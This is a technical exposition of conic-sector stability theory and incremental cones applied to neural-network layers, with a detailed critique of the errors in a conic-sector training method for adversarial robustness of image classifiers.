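An aircraft or a chemical plant has many feedback paths, each with its own poorly known component. Safonov and Athans extended the circle criterion to this situation with their frequency-dependent cones, one for each component. Collect the centres in a diagonal matrix $C(j\omega)$ and the radii in $R(j\omega)$, and let the matrix $G(j\omega)$ describe the linear system that connects the components. The loop must be stable when every component equals its centre, and in the simplest form of the theorem the remaining condition is

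$$\left\| R(j\omega)\,G(j\omega)\,[I + C(j\omega)G(j\omega)]^{-1} \right\| \le 1 \quad \text{for every } \omega,$$

where the bars denote the spectral norm and every component lies strictly inside its cone. This is loop shifting applied to all the components at once. With a single static nonlinearity it reduces to the ordinary circle criterion.

If the largest norm over all frequencies is $m$, all the radii can be multiplied by any common factor less than $1/m$ without violating the condition. In the example with $k = 4$ and centre 1/2, $1/m$ is $\sqrt2$, so the condition still holds for any sector strictly inside the one from −0.21 to 1.21.

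With several components, the test's result depends on the units used to measure the signals. Suppose two components have centre 0 and radius just below 1. The connecting system multiplies the signal from the first to the second by 4 and the signal in the other direction by 0.1. A trip around the loop multiplies a signal by at most 0.4, so the loop is stable, but the connecting system's spectral norm is 4, so the test fails. Measuring one signal in units about 6.3 times as large makes both factors 0.63, and the test succeeds. Safonov and Athans recommend weighting the signals this way to make the test less conservative, and they allow the weights to vary with frequency for linear time-invariant components.

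### Scaled relative graphs

A disc can include behaviour that an element never shows. Ryu, Hannah and Yin introduced a more detailed picture, the scaled relative graph, which Chaffey, Forni and Sepulchre brought to feedback systems. For every pair of inputs, one draws the complex numbers

$$z = \frac{\|\Delta y\|}{\|\Delta u\|}\,e^{\pm j\theta},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\Delta u$ and $\Delta y$. Dividing the squared incremental conic inequality by $\|\Delta u\|^2$ turns it into $|z - c|^2 \le r^2$. An incremental cone is therefore a disc that contains the whole graph, and the incremental gain is the graph's largest distance from the origin.

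A system's graph can be smaller than the disc given by its cone. The system $y_t = 2u_t + u_{t-1}$ has a cone with centre 2 and radius 1, but $\Delta y - 2\Delta u$ always has exactly the norm of $\Delta u$, because a delay preserves norms. Its graph is therefore only the circle bounding the disc. For ReLU acting on signals, the graph fills the disc from 0 to 1, so using the graph instead of the disc cannot raise the limit of 8 in the running example.

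The advantage appears when one combines several elements. Under certain geometric conditions, one can bound the graph of a sum or composition by adding or multiplying the points of the separate graphs. Krebbekx and colleagues use these rules for a loop with an unstable linear part and two static nonlinearities, and find an incremental gain of at most about 4.81. They also bound the incremental gain of a pendulum under two controllers, at about 5.3 and 1.2. In simulation, the controller with the lower bound produced the less oscillatory response.

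But the empty regions of a graph can mislead. Take $G(s) = -2/(s^2 + s + 1)$ and feed its output back unchanged. The closed loop is

$$T(s) = \frac{-2}{s^2 + s - 1},$$

which has a pole at about 0.62 and is therefore unstable. Yet $|T(j\omega)|$ never exceeds 2, and the calculation with graphs gives a finite gain. That gain applies only to inputs whose outputs have finite norm, the same restriction that ruined the false proof for the delayed doubling loop. For stable elements, one can avoid the error by requiring the graphs to stay apart while the feedback grows gradually from zero to full strength. In this example the test then fails at half strength, where the loop equation has no solution for a constant input. Krebbekx and colleagues handle unstable linear elements by adding to the graph the regions that Nyquist's encirclement rule forbids.

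Chen, Khong and Sepulchre (2026), in *Scaled Relative Graph Separation for Unbounded Nonlinear Systems*, take another route for elements such as the integrator, whose graph is the imaginary axis without zero. Scaling an integrator down to nothing is not a continuous change in the sense that the proof needs, so they allow other paths from a stable loop to the one of interest. Their theorem also assumes that the other element, $C$, satisfies

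$$\|\Delta y - \Delta x\|_T \le L\,\|\Delta u - \Delta v\|_T$$

for any two pairs of inputs, with differences $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$ and output differences $\Delta y$ and $\Delta x$. This is a severe restriction. If two pairs have the same input difference, their output differences must agree as well, wherever the inputs lie. Since $C$ also maps zero to zero, it has to be linear. The theorem therefore admits a nonlinear element that contains an integrator, but its partner cannot be a saturation or a ReLU.

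## Neural network layers as cones, and what depth does to them

Biases cancel when one output of a layer is subtracted from another, and a weight matrix has radius zero if the cone's centre is the matrix itself. All of a neural network's radius therefore comes from its activation functions.

### Activation functions as cones

If the input to ReLU changes by $\Delta u$, its output changes by $\Delta y = s\,\Delta u$. The factor $s$ is 1 when both inputs are positive, 0 when both are negative, and somewhere in between when their signs differ. Since $s$ is never more than ½ away from ½,

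$$|\Delta y - \tfrac12\Delta u| \le \tfrac12|\Delta u|.$$

ReLU has an incremental cone with centre ½ and radius ½. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 instead of by zero, so $s$ lies between $\alpha$ and 1. The centre is therefore $(1+\alpha)/2$ and the radius is $(1-\alpha)/2$. For $\alpha = 0.1$ these are 0.55 and 0.45.

Squaring the scalar inequality and summing over the entries gives the same cone for a whole vector. The summed inequality is weaker than the separate ones because it also allows maps that move a change from one neuron to another, which ReLU cannot do.

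Convex analysis calls the operators in these cones averaged. An operator $R$ is averaged with constant $t$ if $R = (1-t)I + tQ$, where $Q$ has incremental gain at most 1. Then $R - (1-t)I = tQ$, so $R$ has an incremental cone with centre $1-t$ and radius $t$, and its slopes are $1-2t$ and 1. An operator with $t = 1/2$ is firmly nonexpansive. ReLU is firmly nonexpansive because $\max(0,u) = \tfrac12u + \tfrac12|u|$. Combettes and Pesquet (2019) point this out in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* and show that most common activations are averaged operators.

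Many activation functions are also proximal operators. The proximal operator of a convex function $f$ sends $x$ to the number $z$ that minimises $\tfrac12(z-x)^2 + f(z)$. If $f$ is zero for nonnegative numbers and infinite for negative ones, the minimiser is the nonnegative number nearest to $x$, which is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, prove that a scalar activation has slopes between 0 and 1 exactly when it is the proximal operator of some convex function. They believed the result was new, but Combettes and Pesquet had already quoted an equivalent statement from earlier work.

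| Activation | Slopes | Centre | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, tanh, softplus | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sigmoid | 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Swish | −0.10 to 1.10 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| GELU | −0.13 to 1.13 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Sine | −1 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Softmax | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Except for sine, the upper slopes are the Lipschitz constants given in the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), and the lower slopes follow from the same derivatives. The survey corrects earlier work that gave the sigmoid a constant of 1. Swish and GELU are smooth functions similar to ReLU, but they decrease slightly over part of the negative range, so their lower slopes are negative. Their centres are exactly ½ because subtracting $u/2$ from either function leaves an even function, whose slopes at $u$ and $-u$ are equal in size and opposite in sign.

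Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities, so it acts on a whole vector instead of on single entries. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) shows that softmax's Lipschitz constant is exactly ½ and that $\langle \Delta u, \Delta y\rangle \ge 2\|\Delta y\|^2$, which is the slope inequality for slopes 0 and ½. The ratio of output change to input change comes close to ½ when two scores tie far above all the others. Researchers had long taken the constant to be 1, often citing a bound that Gao and Pavel proved in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function* (2017).

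If the inputs stay within a known range, the cone can be narrower. In *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020) use an activation's smallest and largest slopes on the interval its input can reach. On inputs between −1 and 1, for example, tanh has slopes of 0.42 to 1, so the cone's radius falls from 0.5 to 0.29. For a ReLU whose input never changes sign, the radius is zero.

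### Attention has no global cone

The attention layers of transformers, the networks behind most language models, do not fit this scheme. An attention layer replaces each token, a vector that represents a piece of text or an image, with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights come from applying softmax to the inner products between tokens, so the inputs determine the weights that multiply them. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

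Attention has no incremental cone over all inputs, whatever the centre, as an example with three single-number tokens shows. Let the tokens be 0, 10 and −10, and let the weight that the first token gives to each token $x_j$ be proportional to $e^{x_1x_j}$. At $x_1 = 0$ all the weights are equal, and the weighted average is 0. If $x_1$ moves to 0.01, the weights on 10 and −10 become about 0.37 and 0.30, and the average rises to about 0.67, which is 67 times the change in $x_1$. If the other two tokens are 100 and −100, the factor for very small changes is about 6,700, because it grows with the variance of the tokens. The gain therefore has no upper bound, whereas a cone with centre $c$ and radius $r$ would limit it to $|c| + r$.

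Finite bounds do exist for inputs of limited size. Luo and colleagues compare several of them, the newest from *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025). For one attention head at the input $x$, it is

$$\|W_V\|\left(\|P\| + 2\|x\|^2\|A\|\,m\right),$$

where $P$ contains the attention weights, $A$ is the matrix in the inner products, and $W_V$ transforms the tokens before averaging. The number $m$ is the largest spectral norm of softmax's Jacobian over the rows of $P$. It is zero if every token attends to a single token, $1/n$ if attention is spread evenly over $n$ tokens, and never more than ½. In the three-token example the bound is about 134, twice the true factor. On 5,000 photographs and every layer of a large vision transformer, *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* found it tighter than earlier bounds.

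One can also change the layer. Kim and colleagues replace the inner product in attention with a negative squared distance and use the same matrix for queries and keys. The resulting layer has a global Lipschitz bound that grows roughly as $\sqrt N\log N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) obtains a bound of 1 for its version of attention, but only if the inputs have unit norm.

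Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. It turns $(0.001, -0.001)$ into $(1, -1)$ and $(-0.001, 0.001)$ into $(-1, 1)$, so it magnifies the difference between the two inputs a thousandfold. This factor grows without limit as the entries within each input approach each other. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) say they know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older standard design for images.

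### Rules for combining cones

If two maps $H_1$ and $H_2$ have incremental cones with centres $c_1, c_2$ and radii $r_1, r_2$, then by the triangle inequality their sum $H_1 + H_2$ has an incremental cone with centre $c_1 + c_2$ and radius $r_1 + r_2$.

If the output $y$ of $H_1$ is the input of $H_2$, whose output is $z$, then

$$\Delta z - c_1c_2\Delta x = (\Delta z - c_2\Delta y) + c_2(\Delta y - c_1\Delta x).$$

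The first bracket has norm at most $r_2\|\Delta y\| \le r_2(|c_1| + r_1)\|\Delta x\|$, and the second has norm at most $r_1\|\Delta x\|$. The composition therefore has

$$c = c_1c_2, \qquad r = |c_1|r_2 + |c_2|r_1 + r_1r_2.$$

Adding the two gives $|c| + r = (|c_1| + r_1)(|c_2| + r_2)$, so the gain bound of the composition is the product of the two gain bounds.

The lower slopes do not multiply in this way. The system $y_t = 2u_t + u_{t-1}$ has slopes 1 and 3. Two copies in series produce $4u_t + 4u_{t-1} + u_{t-2}$, and the rule gives centre 4 and radius 5, so the slopes are −1 and 9. No smaller radius is possible at that centre, because a constant input comes out nine times as large. But centre 5 has a radius of only $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.47$, so the lower slope is positive, at 0.53. The product $c_1c_2$ is a convenient centre but not necessarily the best one.

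A cone with a positive lower slope $a$ also has an inverse rule. Dividing the slope inequality $\langle \Delta y - a\Delta x,\ \Delta y - b\Delta x\rangle \le 0$ by $ab$ gives

$$\left\langle \Delta x - \tfrac1a\Delta y,\ \Delta x - \tfrac1b\Delta y\right\rangle \le 0,$$

so the inverse map has slopes $1/b$ and $1/a$. In terms of the original cone, its centre is $c/(c^2 - r^2)$ and its radius is $r/(c^2 - r^2)$. The inverse always exists, because solving $y = cx + g(x)$ for $x$ amounts to repeating $x \leftarrow (y - g(x))/c$, and each repetition shrinks errors by the factor $r/c$, which is below 1.

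### Two layers with a matrix centre

Now consider the network $y = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x + b_1) + b_2$. By the cone of ReLU, the change in the hidden layer differs from $\tfrac12W_1\Delta x$ by at most $\tfrac12\|W_1\Delta x\|$. Multiplying by $W_2$ gives

$$\left\|\Delta y - \tfrac12W_2W_1\Delta x\right\| \le \tfrac12\|W_2\|\|W_1\|\|\Delta x\|.$$

The network thus has the matrix centre $\tfrac12W_2W_1$ and radius $\tfrac12\|W_2\|\|W_1\|$, and its Lipschitz constant is at most

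$$\tfrac12\left(\|W_2W_1\| + \|W_2\|\|W_1\|\right).$$

This is the two-layer case of a theorem by Combettes and Pesquet. It improves on the product of norms whenever the direction that $W_1$ stretches most is not the one that $W_2$ stretches most.

Take

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have norm 1, so the product of norms is 1. The matrices' product is 0.1 times the identity, so the conic bound is $(0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55$. The true Lipschitz constant is 0.1, since each input passes through its own neuron, with one weight of 1 and one of 0.1.

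The conic bound is too high because the cone for the whole hidden vector contains maps other than ReLU, such as the one that replaces both entries with their average. This map would turn the hidden change $(1, 0)$ into (½, ½), which $W_2$ would turn into (0.05, 0.5), a magnification of about 0.50. ReLU cannot move a change from one neuron to another, and a semidefinite program can use this by weighting each neuron's inequality separately. Combettes and Pesquet also prove that $\|W_2W_1\|$ is a Lipschitz constant if no weight is negative and the activations act entry by entry. In this example it equals 0.1.

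That result fails for activations that mix entries. In another of their examples, both weight matrices have positive entries, and the activation is tanh applied in rotated coordinates. A small perturbation grows by a factor of 58.18, although $\|W_2W_1\|$ is 54.72. The conic bound is 60.50, and the product of norms is 66.29.

For three layers, their theorem writes each of the two hidden activations as $\tfrac12I + \tfrac12Q$ and multiplies out before taking norms:

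$$\tfrac14\big(\|W_3W_2W_1\| + \|W_3W_2\|\|W_1\| + \|W_3\|\|W_2W_1\| + \|W_3\|\|W_2\|\|W_1\|\big).$$

Applying the composition rule layer by layer would give a slightly weaker bound, with $\|W_3\|\|W_2\|\|W_1\|$ in place of the second term, because it takes the norm of $W_1$ before $W_3$ and $W_2$ are combined. Combettes and Pesquet tested the formula on 1,000 random networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 neurons, and 3 outputs. Its bound averaged 67 per cent of the product of norms. They also computed the largest norm of the network's matrix over all patterns of active and inactive neurons. This bound averaged 45 per cent of the product, but it requires checking up to 65,536 patterns for these 16 hidden neurons, and each further neuron doubles the number.

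### Residual blocks

Many deep networks consist of residual blocks, which compute $y = x + f(x)$. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $\rho$, the block has an incremental cone with centre 1 and radius $\rho$. Luo and colleagues give the gain bound $1 + \rho$, and the cone also gives the lower slope $1 - \rho$. A gain bound above 1 is not enough to conclude that skip connections reduce robustness.

By the composition rule, $n$ such blocks have centre 1 and radius $(1+\rho)^n - 1$. One can read this formula as a sum over paths through the network, where a signal either skips $f$ or passes through it at each block. The path that skips every block contributes the centre, and all the others contribute to the radius.

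For $\rho = 0.1$ the radius is $1.1^n - 1$, which is 0.95 after seven blocks and 1.14 after eight. From the eighth block on, the lower slope is negative and the composed cone no longer guarantees that different inputs give different outputs. They still do, because each block is invertible by the inverse rule and keeps at least 0.9 of the size of any change in its input. Eight blocks together keep at least $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$ of it. Kim and colleagues describe how invertible residual networks, introduced by Behrmann and colleagues, use this invertibility. Running the network backwards means solving each block by repeating $x \leftarrow y - f(x)$.

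The composed cone also stops guaranteeing the direction of the output change after fewer blocks than necessary. A block with radius 0.1 turns a change by at most $\arcsin 0.1 \approx 5.74$ degrees, and the total turn across successive blocks is at most the sum of their angles. Fifteen blocks can therefore turn a change by no more than 86.1 degrees, so the output change still points partly along the input change. Sixteen blocks can turn it by more than a right angle, for example if each one rotates its input by 5.74 degrees and multiplies it by 0.995.

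A designer can keep the composed radius below 1 at any depth by giving each block a smaller radius as the number of blocks grows. If the radii $\rho_k$ add up to less than $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, then $\prod(1+\rho_k) < 2$. For 100 equal blocks, each radius can be up to about 0.0069.

### What depth does to direction and gain

Without skip connections, the centre shrinks quickly with depth. Applying the composition rule to ten ReLUs in a row gives centre $1/1024$ and radius $1023/1024$, which is nearly a gain bound of 1. But ten ReLUs in a row are the same function as one, which has centre and radius $1/2$. The rule gives a looser cone because its result depends only on the cones of the maps, not on the maps themselves.

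The loss is real when weight matrices come between the activations. Suppose that a network has $n$ layers with orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, and that a ReLU follows each one. Let $V = W_n\cdots W_1$ be the linear network that remains when one removes the ReLUs. For a firmly nonexpansive map,

$$\|\Delta y\|^2 \le \|\Delta u\|^2 - \|\Delta u - \Delta y\|^2.$$

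Summing these inequalities over the layers, in coordinates that undo the rotations, gives a cone with centre $V/(n+1)$ and radius $n/(n+1)$. This centre shrinks much more slowly than $V/2^n$, but at ten layers it is only $V/11$, and the cone allows the network's output change to be as much as −0.82 times that of the linear network.

A network with two neurons per layer can come close to this. When one neuron is active and the other inactive, ReLU projects a change onto a line, and the weight matrices determine which line. If the matrices place each line 18 degrees from the previous one, each projection multiplies the length of the change by $\cos 18° \approx 0.951$. After ten layers the change has turned through 180 degrees and kept 61 per cent of its length, so the network responds in the opposite direction to the linear network $V$.

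The gain bound of this network is still 1 at every depth, because each layer has gain at most 1 and gain bounds multiply. Without skip connections, the cone of a deep network therefore gives little more information than its gain bound, and two networks with the same gain bound can respond to the same perturbation in opposite directions. The product of gains still limits the size of the response, but it can be far too high. For the two diagonal matrices, the product is 1 and the true constant is 0.1.

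## Training layers against a conic condition: the Lyapunov method of Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff

Spectral-norm regularisation keeps the layers' spectral norms small during training, which limits their product and therefore the network's Lipschitz constant. Yoshida and Miyato had already tried this, as had Farnia, Zhang and Tse, and others, generally with the same limit for every layer. Rahnama and colleagues set out to derive a separate limit for each layer from Zames' conic sectors. Their 2019 preprint contains the proofs in its appendices, and the paper appeared at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in 2020.

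The method treats each layer as a map from inputs to outputs and requires that map to lie in an incremental cone. Although the title refers to Lyapunov, the method does not involve finding a function that decreases along a system's motion.

### From a cone to a limit on the weights

Each layer $l$ receives two numbers, $\delta_l > 0$ and $\nu_l$, with $\delta_l\nu_l \le 1/4$. The aim is that any two inputs to the layer satisfy

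$$\langle \Delta u, \Delta y\rangle \ge \delta_l\|\Delta y\|^2 + \nu_l\|\Delta u\|^2,$$

which is the cone in its two-parameter form. According to the paper's theorem on single layers, this holds whenever the weight matrix obeys

$$\|W_l\| \le \frac{1}{\delta_l^2} + \frac{2|\nu_l|}{\delta_l}.$$

For $\delta_l = 0.92$ and $\nu_l = 0.27$, the limit is 1.77.

A second theorem joins the layers. It gives the whole network a pair $(\delta, \nu)$ and, for three layers, uses the matrix

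$$P = \begin{pmatrix} \nu_1 - \nu & -\tfrac12 & 0 & \tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & \delta_1 + \nu_2 & -\tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & -\tfrac12 & \delta_2 + \nu_3 & -\tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & -\tfrac12 & \delta_3 - \delta \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $P$ is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive, then adding the three layers' inequalities gives the same kind of inequality for the whole network. A corollary then bounds the change in the network's output:

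$$\|\Delta y\|^2 \le \left(\frac{1}{\delta^2} + \frac{2\nu}{\delta}\right)\|\Delta x\|^2.$$

One picks the pairs before training, partly by cross-validation, and computes the limits. During training, power iteration estimates each norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by $W_l$ and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction that $W_l$ stretches most. The training then regularises the norm towards its limit. A convolution is also multiplication by a matrix, so the same limit applies to it. Rahnama and colleagues add that pooling layers, which summarise small windows of an image, only shrink changes. For max pooling this is true if the windows do not overlap. If they do, one pixel can be the maximum of several windows, so its change can appear in the output several times.

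### Accuracy under attack

The smallest experiment used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and a network with layers of 50, 20 and 10 neurons. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), took 100 small steps that each increased the network's error while keeping the perturbation no larger than $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it moved the output of an ordinarily trained network by 1.233 on average, compared with 0.244, 0.202 and 0.170 for three networks with norm limits.

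Rahnama and colleagues trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For networks trained with both norm limits and attacked images (adversarial training), they report an accuracy of at least 73 per cent at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 63 per cent at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, although one of the three networks reached only 62.6 per cent at $\varepsilon = 0.4$. With adversarial training but no norm limits, AlexNet scored 74.1 and 57.3 per cent, so the limits helped mainly against the stronger attack. Without adversarial training, the accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ was 36.7 per cent for the ordinary network and between 41.5 and 51.0 per cent for those with norm limits.

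Some of the other baselines are of little use. When Rahnama and colleagues trained the ordinary AlexNet on images from a single-step attack, the training failed, and the network scored 10 per cent at every attack size, no better than guessing among ten classes.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they tested the 50-layer residual network ResNet50 with only the single-step attack. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the best limited network scored 61 per cent, against 57 for ordinary training. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$ the scores were 38 and 34. Under the 100-step attack, a limited residual network for photographs of house numbers scored 87 per cent against 85 for ordinary training at the smallest attack size, and 49 against 43 at the largest.

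The results were less consistent under the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's decision. On MNIST, in the harsher of two settings, the three limited networks were 37.5, 46.6 and 47.0 per cent accurate, compared with 38.2 per cent for the ordinary network.

### A small norm does not put a layer in its cone

The theorem on single layers is false. With $\delta = 1$ and $\nu = 0.24$, the cone has slopes 0.4 and 0.6 and the norm limit is 1.48. A layer with a single neuron and $W = -1$ meets the limit, but its output never moves in the same direction as its input. The inner product $\langle \Delta u, \Delta y\rangle$ is therefore never positive, which violates the cone inequality because its right-hand side is always positive.

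No upper limit on the norm of $W$ can guarantee a positive $\nu$, because the zero matrix satisfies every such limit. When $W = 0$, the output stays constant, whereas a lower slope of 0.4 requires it to change by at least 0.4 times the change in the input.

The preprint's proof starts from the cone inequality and applies a bound that is true for any two vectors,

$$\langle \Delta u, \Delta y\rangle \le \frac{1}{2\delta}\|\Delta u\|^2 + \frac{\delta}{2}\|\Delta y\|^2.$$

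Together they give $\|\Delta y\|^2 \le (1/\delta^2 - 2\nu/\delta)\|\Delta u\|^2$. Every layer in the cone satisfies this inequality, but so do many layers outside it, so the proof uses a necessary condition as if it were sufficient.

Two smaller errors loosen the limit further. The proof replaces $-\nu$ with $|\nu|$, so the theorem permits larger weights as a positive $\nu$ increases, when it should permit smaller ones because the cone narrows. The derivation also bounds the square of the spectral norm, but the theorem applies that bound to the norm itself. For $\delta = 0.92$ and $\nu = 0.27$, the theorem allows a norm of 1.77, while the derivation would allow only 1.33.

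Rahnama and colleagues prefer $\delta$ and $\nu$ to be positive, but a ReLU layer can never have a positive $\nu$, because some change in its input always leaves the output unchanged. This happens either because $W$ sends that change to zero or because every neuron is inactive. A leaky ReLU layer can have a positive $\nu$, but the values in the paper require a much larger leaky slope $\alpha$ than the common choices of 0.1 or 0.01. With $\delta = 0.9$ and $\nu = 0.27$, the cone's slopes are 0.46 and 0.65. The layer acts as $W$ where all its neurons are active and as $\alpha W$ where all are inactive, and both fit into the cone only if $\alpha$ is at least 0.71.

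Each layer of the MNIST network also has fewer outputs than inputs, going from 784 pixels to 50 neurons, then to 20 and to 10, so the inner product of a layer's input and output is undefined. Padding the output with zeros would define it but rule out a positive $\nu$.

A positive lower slope calls for weights that are large in the right direction. The same group had tried to enforce this in a workshop paper, Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019), in *Connecting Lyapunov Control Theory to Adversarial Attacks*. It considers only perturbations that change every input by the same amount, and its training penalty pushes the sum of each layer's weights above a minimum. For $N$ layers, the resulting bound is

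$$\|\Delta y\|^2 \le \frac{\beta}{2\left(\kappa - \rho - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)}\|\Delta x\|^2, \qquad \rho > \frac{\cos\left(\pi/(N+1)\right)^{N+1}}{\nu_1\nu_2\cdots\nu_N},$$

where one may choose $\kappa$ and $\beta$ almost freely, provided the denominator stays positive.

This bound is false too. Suppose a network has three layers of one neuron, each layer multiplies a positive signal by 10, and the leaky slope is 0.5. The weights are large enough for $\nu_l = 4.9$, so $\rho = 0.01$ is permitted. With $\beta = 1$ and $\kappa = 1.5$, the bound on the squared ratio is about 0.51, but the true value is a million. The error is that the corollary treats $\kappa$ as a free parameter, while the underlying theorem only guarantees that some positive $\kappa$ exists.

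The paper reports no violation on five regression data sets, with networks of up to 12 hidden layers. Rahnama and colleagues acknowledged that this adversary is weak and meant the work to illustrate what control theory might offer. Their next paper limits the size of the weights instead, which at least limits the gain.

### The test that joins the layers

If all layers have the same width and lie in their cones, the algebra behind $P$ is correct. The trouble is in satisfying it. The preprint works through an example for three layers and arrives at

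$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.03 & -\tfrac12 & 0 & \tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1.24 & -\tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & -\tfrac12 & 1.11 & -\tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & -\tfrac12 & 0.08 \end{pmatrix},$$

which it describes as diagonally dominant and positive definite. Diagonal dominance would need a first entry of at least 1, the combined size of the others in its row. Positive definiteness would need a positive determinant for the top left two-by-two block, which is $0.03 \times 1.24 - 0.25 = -0.21$. (The entry 1.11 is also a slip, as $\delta_2 + \nu_3$ is $0.78 + 0.23 = 1.01$.)

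Better numbers would not have rescued the example. The preprint's recipe requires $\delta_1 + \nu_2 > 1$ and $\delta_2 + \nu_3 > 1$, and it wants the network's own $\delta$ and $\nu$ to be positive. The most favourable case is $\delta_l\nu_l = 1/4$, where each layer can only multiply its input by its centre, $c_l = 1/(2\delta_l)$. Even with $\delta$ and $\nu$ reduced to zero, $P$ is then positive definite only if

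$$\frac{1}{c_1c_2} + \frac{c_3}{c_1} + c_2c_3 < 2.$$

In terms of the centres, the recipe requires $1/c_1 + c_2 > 2$ and $1/c_2 + c_3 > 2$, so the product of the two left sides must exceed 4. That product equals the sum above plus 1. The sum therefore exceeds 3, and no three-layer design can satisfy all the conditions at once.

Part of the reason is that $P$ gives every layer's inequality the same weight. For example, three layers that each pass their input on unchanged also do so together, but they fail the test. Multiplying the inequalities by suitable positive numbers before adding them would make this case pass. The workshop paper had included such multipliers.

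### The printed bound and the measured changes

The corollary on the output can be compared with the MNIST measurements. For $\delta = 0.89$ and $\nu = 0.28$, the factor $1/\delta^2 + 2\nu/\delta$ is 1.89, so a perturbation of size $\varepsilon = 0.1$ should change the output by at most $\sqrt{1.89 \times 0.1^2} = 0.138$. The preprint gives a bound of 0.435, which is $\sqrt{1.89 \times 0.1}$, with $\varepsilon$ left unsquared. The other rows have the same error.

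| Network | Mean change at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Printed bound | Corollary's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\delta = 0.89$, $\nu = 0.28$ | 0.244 | 0.435 | 0.138 |
| $\delta = 0.95$, $\nu = 0.26$ | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.129 |
| $\delta = 1.1$, $\nu = 0.22$ | 0.170 | 0.352 | 0.111 |

All three means exceed what the corollary allows for any single image. The same happens at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and 0.3.

The figures might be consistent if $\varepsilon$ were proportional to the perturbation's length but smaller than it, for instance if the attack software limited the change in each pixel separately. This is a guess, since the paper specifies Euclidean length, but it would fit the output changes, which grew threefold, from 0.244 to 0.736, as $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.1 to 0.3. If $\varepsilon$ were the squared length, the printed bounds would be right, but the output changes should have grown with the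 square root of $\varepsilon$, by a factor of only about 1.7.

Rahnama and colleagues note that the measured changes get closer to the bounds as $\varepsilon$ increases, and take this as a sign that the bounds are tight. A simpler explanation is that the measurements grow in proportion to $\varepsilon$, while the misprinted bounds grow only in proportion to its square root. If both trends continued, the measured mean for the first network would exceed its printed bound at about $\varepsilon = 0.31$, just beyond the largest attack in the table.

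The product of the layers' norms gives a valid bound. The first network's design limits the norm of each of its three layers to 1.83, so if training respected those limits, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most $1.83^3 \approx 6.1$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the output can then change by at most 0.61.

### What the norm limits achieved

If the cones played no part, the product of the limits alone should account for the results. This can be checked for the CIFAR-10 experiments because the preprint lists the limits for every network. The products below are calculated from those lists, and the accuracies are for the 100-step attack without adversarial training.

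| Limits on AlexNet's five layers | Product | Accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ (%) | Accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.0 | 36.7 |
| 2.52 on four layers, then 2.02 | 81 | 74.3 | 41.5 |
| 2.0 on every layer | 32 | 71.7 | 50.0 |
| 2.02 on four layers, then 1.76 | 29 | 73.1 | 50.4 |
| 1.76, then 2.46 on three layers, then 1.01 | 26 | 72.0 | 51.0 |
| Three designs with varied limits | 22 | 72.0–72.2 | 52.0–52.3 |
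| 1.6 on every layer | 10 | 66.5 | 52.2 |
| 1.0 on every layer | 1 | 43.7 | 41.9 |

Under the strong attack, accuracy rises steadily as the product falls from 81 to 22, then levels off. It collapses when the limits are too tight for the network to learn the task. With a limit of 1.0 on every layer, the network classifies only 44 per cent of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 74 per cent for the designs with a product of 22.

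How a design divides the product among the layers seems to matter very little. The three varied designs allocate their limits differently, but their accuracies are within half a point of each other. Two networks share the global pair $\delta = 0.90$, $\nu = 0.27$, but their products are 29 and 22, and their accuracies at $\varepsilon = 0.4$ differ in the direction expected from their products. In two of the varied designs, the last layer's limit is above what the paper's formula allows, at 3.14 instead of 2.14 in one and 2.81 instead of 1.83 in the other.

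Rahnama and colleagues argue that separate limits for each layer produce better networks than a uniform one. They did not test the fair comparison, a uniform limit of about 1.86, whose product across the layers is also 22. Their closest uniform limit, 2.0, comes within two and a half points of the varied designs at every attack size. Differences that small could be due to chance, and the limits are training targets, not measured norms. Still, the table fits the ordinary explanation that smaller norms give a smaller Lipschitz constant.

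A Lipschitz bound of 22 is far too large to guarantee these accuracies. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, it allows the gap between two class scores to shrink by up to $\sqrt2 \times 22 \times 0.4 \approx 12.4$, so an image whose leading score is ahead by less than that has no guarantee. The experiments show only how the networks performed against particular attacks.

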